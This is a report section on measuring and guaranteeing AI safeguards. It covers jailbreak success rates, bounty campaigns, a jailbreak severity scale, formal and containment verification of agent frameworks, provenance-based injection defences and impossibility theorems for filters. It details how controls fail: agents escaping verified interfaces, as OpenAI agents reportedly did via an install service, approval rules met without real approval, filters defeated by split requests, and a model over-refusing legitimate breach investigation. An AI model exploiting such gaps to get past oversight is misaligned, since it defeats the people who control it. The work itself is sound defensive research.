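The most common measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on which attacks are tried. For example, adding a thousand weak attempts to a test lowers the rate without making the safeguard stronger.

Adaptive campaigns produce few successes and many failed queries, so Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They define a serious vulnerability as an attack that works on most of the test questions. Their four published rates are based on small counts, so the margins of error are wide.

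| Filter design | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Plausible range per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four ranges overlap. If the oldest and newest designs were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the newest would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The rates also give every query equal weight, although an expert's hundredth attempt may be a stronger test than a beginner's thousandth. The rate for the two-stage design without a probe excludes the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty programme.

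Testers found serious vulnerabilities at almost the same rate per query in the exchange classifier and the two-stage design, but they took less time to find one in the two-stage design, about 33 hours on average. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between the two campaigns, so both comparisons are approximate.

The cost of breaking a safeguard is closer to what an attacker would care about. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost estimates allow comparisons between companies, which developers' own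 tests rarely do because each developer uses its own questions and attacks. However, the cost can fall quickly once somebody publishes a working method or automates the search for one.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

None of these measures distinguishes a jailbreak that reveals a textbook exercise from one that could help shut down a power station. After the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, Anthropic and several partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes. They took inspiration from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

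| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The output speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It works at once, with little skill |
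| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Because the scores are added, a technique that helps attackers a great deal could still get a modest total if it is narrow and secret. Reviewers can therefore raise the level, for example if the technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

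Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's scored examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. In the other example, which is hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been severe in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw, but would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects it.

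The moving baseline explains much of the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic found that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain was close to zero. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is less reassuring. It reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that the severity is still contested. An agreed scale would not have settled the matter, but it would have focused both sides on which other models could do the same, which outsiders could check.

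Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far less damage in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls live infrastructure. Security teams have already had this problem with CVSS, which does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The newsletter also argues that a scale is unlikely to be credible if the companies being rated maintain it, and favors a body such as OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project and so has a stake in this preference, but the objection to self-rating is sound.

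The proposal has since moved to a wider group of companies, still within the industry. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system in November.

### Who does the testing

The people who know a safeguard best usually have the most reason to want it to pass its tests. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they often depend on the developer for access.

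| Tester | Typical access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including training data and internal scores | Lowest; it also decides what to publish |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the developer provides | Limited, because the developer is the customer |
| Government institute | Can be extensive, under an agreement | Higher, but it may depend on the developer's cooperation |
| Public bounty | The protected system, sometimes with a description of its design | Mixed; many outsiders take part, but the developer selects and pays them |

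Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI extensive access, including prototypes before release, models with and without safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The scores show testers how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which a real attacker usually cannot see. Testing with this much access is excellent for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary attackers will succeed. The institutes also bring national security expertise that few companies have.

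Bounties attract a wider range of people and ideas, but testers must apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality keeps jailbreaks that work away from criminals, but it also means the public has to rely on the company's summary. Anthropic announced another programme in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It had outsiders attack classifiers before their public release, when a discovery could still delay or change the product.

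Contractors can spend longer on a single system than most bounty hunters, but they may have a commercial interest in the results. Apollo sells its own monitoring product and hopes to run regular campaigns for other AI companies. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Anthropic's product against a competitor's. These interests don't make the results wrong, but readers would have more confidence in them if someone independent repeated the tests.

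One way to reduce these conflicts is to separate the people who hold the attacks from the people who build the defences. After its competition, Gray Swan gave CAISI and AISI the full set of attacks. It gave developers only the attacks on their own models and on freely downloadable ones, and held back a portion so that developers could not train on the whole test.

Government access can also depend on developers' goodwill. Anthropic described its work with the two institutes as voluntary, and in June 2026 it promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government tests should be compulsory before the most advanced models are released, alongside tests by the developer and qualified third parties. The weakest point of the present arrangement is that a developer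 unhappy with the testers could stop inviting them. Compulsory testing would address this, but it would do little good unless governments also had enough skilled staff to run the tests.

### Measuring after release

Public release exposes a safeguard to more people than any test, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. After its repair, Anthropic reported a block rate of more than 99%, but this is a result on a fixed test of one known technique. CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers more than the single technique, but Anthropic relayed it without figures.

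Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through a public programme and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also runs stronger classifiers offline to find jailbreaks that the live filters missed. The reports and offline checks give a running count of known failures, but this count is a minimum because it excludes attacks that get past every check.

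Any change to the safeguard, the model or the product can make earlier test results obsolete. For example, when Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, its previously measured miss rate no longer applied. Apollo proposes new testing campaigns whenever a developer releases a new version of a monitor or the models become more dangerous. Between campaigns, a developer can rerun known attacks to check that old weaknesses have not returned, but a clean result does not rule out new ones.

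### A checklist for published claims

1. Find the exact claim. It should name the harm, the kind of attacker and the amount of effort the safeguard withstood.
2. Check that the testers used the version customers get, and not a stricter prototype.
3. Look for the counts behind each percentage, including how many different scenarios the testers used.
4. Find out how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded, and whether they discarded attacks that would have failed anyway.
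5. Look for the false-positive rate at the same threshold, on harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones.
6. Check whether the attackers could adapt, for how long, and what they knew about the safeguard.
7. Find out whether the builders had seen the test cases or used the results to choose settings.
8. If no attack succeeded, divide 3 by the number of separate scenarios to get a rough upper limit.
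9. Find out who paid for the test, who chose the testers and who could prevent publication.
10. Compare the date of the test with later changes to the model and its safeguards, and note which kinds of attack the test left out.

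## Formal verification as a basis for control

Testing can only put an upper limit on how often a safeguard fails, no matter how many attacks it survives. Formal verification provides a stronger guarantee, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification in every case the proof covers.

### What a proof about software establishes

Suppose an agent may read files only inside a folder called /project. It asks for a file by its path, the text that gives the file's location, and a small program opens the file only if the path begins with "/project/". A tester could try a million paths and still miss one that breaks the rule, but a proof needs only two cases. If the path begins with "/project/", the program opens a file that the rule permits. If it doesn't, the program opens nothing. Every possible path falls under one of these cases, so the rule holds even for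 requests that no tester would think of.

The agent will make many requests, so the proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that every file opened so far had a permitted path. This is true at the start, when the program has opened no files. If it is true before a request, the two cases show that it is still true afterwards, so it holds after any number of requests. The argument does not depend on the agent's reasons for asking, and the result is the same for a careless agent and a brilliant, malicious one.

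The proof rests on assumptions that can fail in practice. The rule restricts how the path begins, but the agent's owner cares where the file is, and file systems allow shortcuts that make a path beginning in one folder lead to a file in another. A specification that excludes this has to describe accurately how the file system follows paths. The program must also be the agent's only route to the files. If the agent can also run any shell command, the proof is still correct but provides very little protection. Finally, the computer has to run the same program that was verified, on an operating system and hardware that work as expected.

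Nobody has a comparable proof about a large language model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that very high confidence in a component requires understanding thoroughly how it works. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI, whose inner workings come from training and are opaque. They would trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and verifiable.

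### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would extend proof from software to the AI's effects on the world. It starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

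A "guaranteed safe" AI would come with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts.

| Part | What it does | Example: an AI that designs DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | How molecular structures cause disease |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin |
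| Verifier | Checks the AI or its output against the specification, using the world model | A proof that the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit |

The verifier has to approve the AI's output before it can affect the world, so it doesn't matter how developers built the AI or whether anyone understands it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, of which ordinary tests and automated attacks reach Level 5 at most. A strong guarantee needs at least Level 8, where evaluators know how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't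 covered. A Level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

Even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

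### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof can only apply to a simplified representation of the world. For example, engineers could guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed or that the computer would never short-circuit.

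The proposal's defenders reply that a model can be imprecise and still be right. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, a model that reliably predicts the temperature will stay under 50 is good enough, even if it can't predict the exact figure. A model of human behaviour can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in each case. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but a cautious verifier rejects whatever it can't show to be safe, and in a poorly understood field that may be nearly everything.

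Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling which DNA is dangerous would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders of formal verification have suggested two ways around this. A verifier could reject any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells, although it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Or a DNA-making machine could accept only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Software can provably enforce such a list, but the board would still have to work out which sequences are dangerous.

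Many harms are also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises against it. They suggest specifying safety for a whole system, which can be easier than specifying it for each part. For example, a rule against collisions makes sense for a self-driving car, even though nobody can define exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian. They also suggest using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two of them disagree.

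The last objection is that nobody has demonstrated the idea on a large scale. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals "speculative". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate the idea in a programme that Dalrymple led. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis was that frontier AI could have real economic impact in safety-critical fields. The plan included £18 million for machine-learning work, and trials of a "gatekeeper" AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme has since turned away from the machine-learning part, expanded another technical area and shifted its applications mainly towards cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for early results because software, unlike a patient, can be described exactly, but the change leaves the original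 thesis untested.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI to become much more mathematically sophisticated. AI has since become far better at writing machine-checked proofs. This helps more with the verifier than with the world model or the specification, because a proof can be correct even when either of those is wrong.

### Containment verification

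A proof that covers only the agent's software doesn't need a model of molecules or people. Moon and Varshney (2026) take this narrower approach in *Containment Verification* by verifying the agent framework, the ordinary software that receives the AI's chosen action and carries it out. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when operators lose active control.

The framework gives the AI a fixed menu of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and the AI fills in the details. In the proof, Moon and Varshney replace the AI with an empty procedure that may return any action on the menu, an approach known as "havoc" semantics. The proof must hold for every action the procedure could return, so it covers any AI that could take its place, however capable.

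This approach can enforce any condition on the action, its details, the resulting event and the state of the software. It can stop an agent from reading outside the folder, for example, but not from lying, because whether the agent is lying depends on what its words mean.

### The soundness theorem

The full program contains many details irrelevant to safety. Moon and Varshney therefore write a simplified version that keeps only what matters for safety, and prove that it is safe. They then prove that everything the full program does has a counterpart in the simplified version.

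The simplified version and the program both run in steps. Let s and s′ be the states of the simplified version before and after a step, and let p and p′ be the corresponding states of the program. The AI chooses an action a, and the step then produces an event, called e in the simplified version and f in the program. The event may be that a file opens, or nothing if the software refuses the action. The sign ≈ means that two states or two events match. Safe₁ is the safety condition for a step of the simplified version, and Safe₂ is the safety condition for a step of the program.

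| Assumption | In symbols | For the file-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| The simplified version is safe for every sequence of actions | Safe₁(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every i, whatever a₀, a₁, a₂, … are | It never records a file outside the folder |
| The starting states match | s₀ ≈ p₀ | Neither version has opened anything |
| Every step of the program has a counterpart | If s ≈ p and the program can go from p to p′ with action a and event f, the simplified version can go from s to some s′ with the same a and some e, where s′ ≈ p′ and e ≈ f | When the program opens a file, the simplified version can record the same file |
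| Safety carries over | For matched steps, Safe₁(s, a, e, s′) ⇒ Safe₂(p, a, f, p′) | If the recorded file is inside the folder, so is the opened one |

Both versions must also have some result for every action, which is why a refusal counts as a step. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that

Safe₂(pᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ, pᵢ₊₁) for every i ≥ 0

In words, every step of the program is safe, whatever actions the AI chooses and however it chooses them.

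In any run of the program, the program and its simplified version start in matching states, so the program's first step has a counterpart in the simplified version with the same action. The two versions are then in matching states again, so the second step also has a counterpart, and so on for as long as the program runs. Together, the counterparts form a run of the simplified version with exactly the actions the AI chose. This run is safe because the simplified version is safe for every sequence of actions. Safety carries over from each counterpart to the matching step of the program, so every step of the program is safe.

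The AI's only role in this argument is to supply a list of actions, and the first assumption covers every possible list. The proof is short because nearly all the work is in showing that the assumptions hold for real software.

### The PocketFlow result

Moon and Varshney formally verified a version of PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code for building agents. A PocketFlow workflow is a set of steps joined by arrows, and the chosen action determines which arrow the program follows. The verified version offers four types of action. It lets the agent read only files whose path is under a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps.

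Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the simplified version, the safety conditions and the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An AI that can read the code may write a condition that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the AI while it wrote the conditions. They also tried the method without this barrier for comparison.

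Moon and Varshney made four runs on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering a question. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Writing the material for Dafny to check took more effort, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

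The researchers believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. The framework is very small, which partly explains the speed. A proof for a framework with dozens of action types would need to cover many more cases, and they have not yet tried a large one such as LangChain.

### A condition that passed because it was empty

Before the final check, each specification had to pass three screening tests. It had to be valid Dafny. It had to reject a proof with most of its content removed, because a specification that accepts an empty proof places no constraint on the proof. It also had to reject a proof with a plausible error planted in it.

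One faulty specification passed all three. The document workflow could open only documents on an approved list, but the template that the AI had to fill in had no place for documents. It did have a list of tool calls, with a condition that every tool on the list was an approved one. When the AI could see the code, it recognised that the workflow had nothing to put on this list and left it empty. The condition was then true in the same way that every guest in an empty hotel has paid the bill. In symbols, with L as the list,

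for every x in L, x is approved

is true whenever L contains nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, although no condition in it restricted which documents the agent opened.

When the AI could not see the code, it put the documents in the list of tool calls. The condition then compared each document with an approved list, although under a misleading name. Dafny returned the same result for both versions, so a customer told only that the workflow was "verified" could not have distinguished them. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the program can reach a state where each such list is not empty.

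### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem protects a deployed agent only if every effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This condition can easily fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant for installing software, and a proof about their framework would not have helped unless it covered that service. The proof also doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox. The menu of actions must also be narrow, because the proof guarantees almost nothing if one of them is "run any shell command".

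The policy also has to be right, because an agent can do damage with an approved tool, just as it can send data out through an approved network destination. If the policy lets an agent delete branches on a shared server, the agent can delete the wrong one and the proof will still hold. The published condition for the folder rule requires each recorded path to start with the folder's name, so it has the problem with shortcuts described earlier unless other software resolves the shortcuts first.

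The running software has to match the version in the proof. Moon and Varshney trust Dafny's checker, its translation into Python and a small piece of code that turns the AI's output into an action. Their proof does not cover timing or what happens when several processes run at once.

Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of the theorem, but its assumptions are more likely to fail, because a more capable AI is more likely to find any way around the interface or any fault in the software beneath it.

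### Runtimes that enforce rules

A developer can also enforce firm rules without proving anything about the software that applies them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One example rule makes an agent wait for the user's approval before transferring money to anyone who is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the AI reconsider. Checking the conditions takes a few milliseconds in runs that last about 10 to 25 seconds.

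Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, or about 91% after excluding 58 unflagged programs that did not contain the requested fault. In a separate test, an agent controlling a robot arm carried out none of the hazardous tasks when the rules were on, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.

The researchers based the rules on the risk descriptions in the test collections themselves. The results therefore show that the language can express known risks, but they are weak evidence about risks that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples. A rule for the robot banned it from pouring anything, which would stop it from watering a plant.

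CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, enforces rules about where data came from. It divides the work between two AIs, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. One sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools and can only supply values that the plan asks for. If the user wants to send Bob a message, a hostile email might supply the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

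CaMeL also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would block the wrong address, but it would also block Bob's real address if the AI had found it in an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove much about where information flows.

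Because CaMeL checks each call only when the agent is about to make it, a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before anything runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. It can then enforce rules about the order of actions, or require the agent to finish something it has started. One rule is for an agent that helps a security team and may disconnect a computer from the network:

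always (disconnect the computer ⇒ approval requested earlier)

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers had constructed, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

The approval rule shows how a specification can fall short of its purpose. It is described as requiring human approval before strong action, but a plan satisfies it by calling the tool that requests approval. Unless that tool waits for an answer, the agent could disconnect the computer before anyone has agreed.

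These systems also block legitimate work. On 97 ordinary tasks that contained no attack, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked the same 17.

### Certificates for a failure rate

Rules about actions can't establish that an AI's answers are truthful or harmless. For text, researchers can instead certify an upper limit on how often the AI breaks a rule. The limit applies to a stated distribution of inputs, such as questions drawn at random from a particular collection.

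Moon and Varshney describe three recent systems of this kind. C³LLM estimates the risk that a conversation of several turns will go wrong, using a standard statistical method called Clopper–Pearson. This extends the 95% upper limit for a test with no failures to tests that have some. If k out of n sampled conversations are harmful, the limit on the true rate is the value of p for which

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, adding the terms for j = 0 to k

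Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations from n. With 2 harmful conversations in 1,000, the limit is about 0.63%, roughly three times the observed rate.

BEAVER calculates limits on the failure rate that involve no sampling error. It handles rules that stay broken once part of an answer breaks them, such as a ban on revealing personal data. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so software can add up the probabilities of all the partial answers that have already broken the rule. Suppose these come to 4%, and complete answers that keep the rule come to 90%. The software hasn't yet examined the other 6%, so the true failure rate lies between 4% and 10%. The third system, Lumos, provides a language for describing the distribution of prompts, including road scenes for models that also process images.

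A certificate is valid only for the distribution it specifies. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so a 0.63% limit on the rate of harmful conversations for ordinary questions does not limit how often attacks succeed. Even for ordinary questions, it would allow up to 6,300 harmful conversations in a million. Moon and Varshney suggest using a proof for an agent's actions and a certificate for its text, but have not yet worked out the mathematics for joining the two guarantees into one.

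## Comparing containment with verification

Containment and verification overlap, because a verified agent framework also checks actions from outside the model and so counts as containment. They differ in their evidence. Developers measure how often filters, monitors and human reviewers make mistakes, whereas a proof rules out one precisely defined kind of mistake, as long as its assumptions hold.

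| Question | Filters, monitors and approval | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| What does it promise? | An error rate, measured on particular cases | No violation of a stated rule, under stated assumptions |
| Which harms does it cover? | Any harm that a classifier or a person can learn to recognise | Only harms that someone can define exactly |
| Does the promise weaken as models improve? | Often, so developers have to keep measuring | The theorem stays true, but its assumptions come under more strain |
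| What does it cost? | Computing and staff time for as long as the system runs | Mostly design work, before release and after each change |
| How does a failure come to light? | Through complaints, monitoring or actual harm | The proof checker rejects a faulty proof, but a wrong rule can look like success |

### Three strengths of guarantee

Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that testers have tried. A distributional guarantee covers a stated distribution of inputs, as certificates for a model's failure rate do. A universal guarantee covers every action the AI could choose. If S stands for the set of situations that a guarantee covers, the ranking is

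S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal)

where ⊆ means that the set on the right contains the set on the left. Moon and Varshney class attack testing, monitoring of a model's reasoning and ordinary sandboxes as empirical. They place training a model to behave well at the distributional level, which is generous, since such training comes with no calculated limit on failures. Only their own method, containment verification, reaches the universal level in their table.

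This ordering of the three guarantees holds only when they concern the same rule and the same part of the system. Suppose testers run 1,000 file requests through a finished product, and one request follows a shortcut out of the permitted folder. The test covers that situation, but a proof based only on the text of each path does not, even though it holds for every path.

Distributional guarantees depend on an assumption that attackers can break. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a way of setting a filter's threshold from past violations so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of future violations gets through. This limit holds only if future violations resemble past ones, and attackers try to make theirs different. A filter can also meet the limit by blocking everything.

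The ranking orders guarantees by strength and ignores how much harm each one covers. Suppose an unsupervised coding agent would cause $100,000 of damage a year, $5,000 by reading files outside its folder and $95,000 by writing dangerous code. A proof that keeps the agent inside the folder prevents $5,000 of damage. A code checker that misses a fifth of the damage from dangerous code prevents $76,000, about 15 times as much, even though the proof ranks higher.

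A strong guarantee is most useful where a single failure would be intolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby note that computer systems controlling dangerous machinery typically need a failure rate below one in a billion demands. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

### Rice's theorem and finite texts

Several researchers argue that no filter could catch everything harmful without also blocking something harmless. One argument starts from a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953 about properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never deletes a file". Unless every program has the property or none does, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

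*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks even numbers in turn, from 4 upward, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled at the time. Monitoring the program could detect a violation but could not prove that one will never happen.

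In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no content filter can determine for every output whether it breaks a rule about meaning. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to the rule that an agent may use only approved software interfaces.

But Rice's theorem is about programs, which may run for ever, while a filter usually judges a finished text of limited length. There are finitely many such texts, so if each has a right verdict, an algorithm could in principle look it up in a complete list. Nobody could write that list, because 100,000 possible tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens. But this obstacle is practical, and a good classifier can partly overcome it by generalising from examples.

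Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to filtering but conceded that the theorem "does not technically apply" to bounded texts and real computers. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state exactly when a filter that makes no mistakes exists. If a model could produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, such a filter always exists, although finding it may be impractical.

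McCann accepts that filters avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but objects that nobody can formally define "harmful". This is a better objection, but it does not depend on Rice's theorem and is at least as damaging to verification as to filters.

The theorem matters more when the text is a program, such as possible malware. With a time limit, a checker can answer the question by running the program for the whole period. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly the full time on some programs. It is often easier to judge each action as the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without error if it sees every action in time to stop it. A verified framework relies on the same principle.

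A filter can also be useful without being right about everything, because it can block whatever it cannot clear. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper with a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper may admit or refuse programs that fall in neither group. Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every finite text and no algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks the rule, a filter that stops everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. These may still be a tiny share of what the model actually writes. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were not typical, and the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the checker.

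Amer and colleagues warn that over-blocking can be dangerous, because a blocked answer may contain a warning or a remedy that someone needs. The model that refused to help investigate the Hugging Face breach is an example. They recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, rather than demanding that a system never produce some kind of meaning.

### Filters weaker than the model

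Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base a different argument on computing power. They consider a filter that reads prompts but has no access to the model's internals. The filter runs much faster than the model, as most commercial filters do, and must accept nearly all of a very large collection of innocent prompts. According to their theorem, for any such collection, there exist a language model and harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

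The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography.

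Erring on the side of blocking does not help, because a filter that cannot distinguish the two groups has to block both at about the same rate. The theorem would not apply to a product that accepts only a short list of approved prompts, but that product would no longer be general-purpose.

Another theorem in the same work covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. It uses a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far more computing power to evaluate than either has. Such a measure could include damage that becomes apparent only years after the model gives an answer.

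Both theorems establish that there is some model such filters cannot protect, and the 2025 paper concedes that its example may behave in a contrived way. The 2026 version answers that one exception is enough, because an outside body imposing a filter needs it to work on every model. This argument is convincing when a regulator wants a single filter for the whole industry, but much weaker when a developer guards one known model and can test the filter on it.

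The theorems also do not cover filters that read the model's internals, as Anthropic's and Google's probes do. The result gives a reason to prefer filters with such access, though it is not evidence that the probes work. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to the internals too.

### Harm in harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that someone can assemble a harmful result from individually harmless answers. A filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. The person has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, so the risk comes mainly from people who already have some expertise. Monitoring an account over time may reveal the pattern, unless the person spreads the requests across several companies.

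A formally verified rule has the same weakness if it checks each action separately, but some rules can keep a running total. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day. Splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around this limit, because the rule adds them up. Nobody has a comparable way to add up the dangerous knowledge in a series of answers.

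### Harms that nobody has specified

A classifier can learn what "harmful" means from labelled examples, even if the people who labelled them could not define the word, whereas a proof checker needs a definition.

Ray's assistant must obey the payment limit, stop sending messages once the user withdraws access, and never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can exactly check amounts, recipients and whether the user has withdrawn access. Deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgement, so the system needs a classifier. A proof can guarantee that the software blocks every message the classifier flags, but if the classifier misses 10% of the offending messages, the verified system will still send them.

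Deception is harder to specify, because a rule against it would have to define what is true, what the AI is trying to convey and what the reader will conclude. Truth alone is too hard to specify, since Amer and colleagues use the logician Kurt Gödel's work to prove that no algorithm can sort every statement of ordinary arithmetic into true and false.

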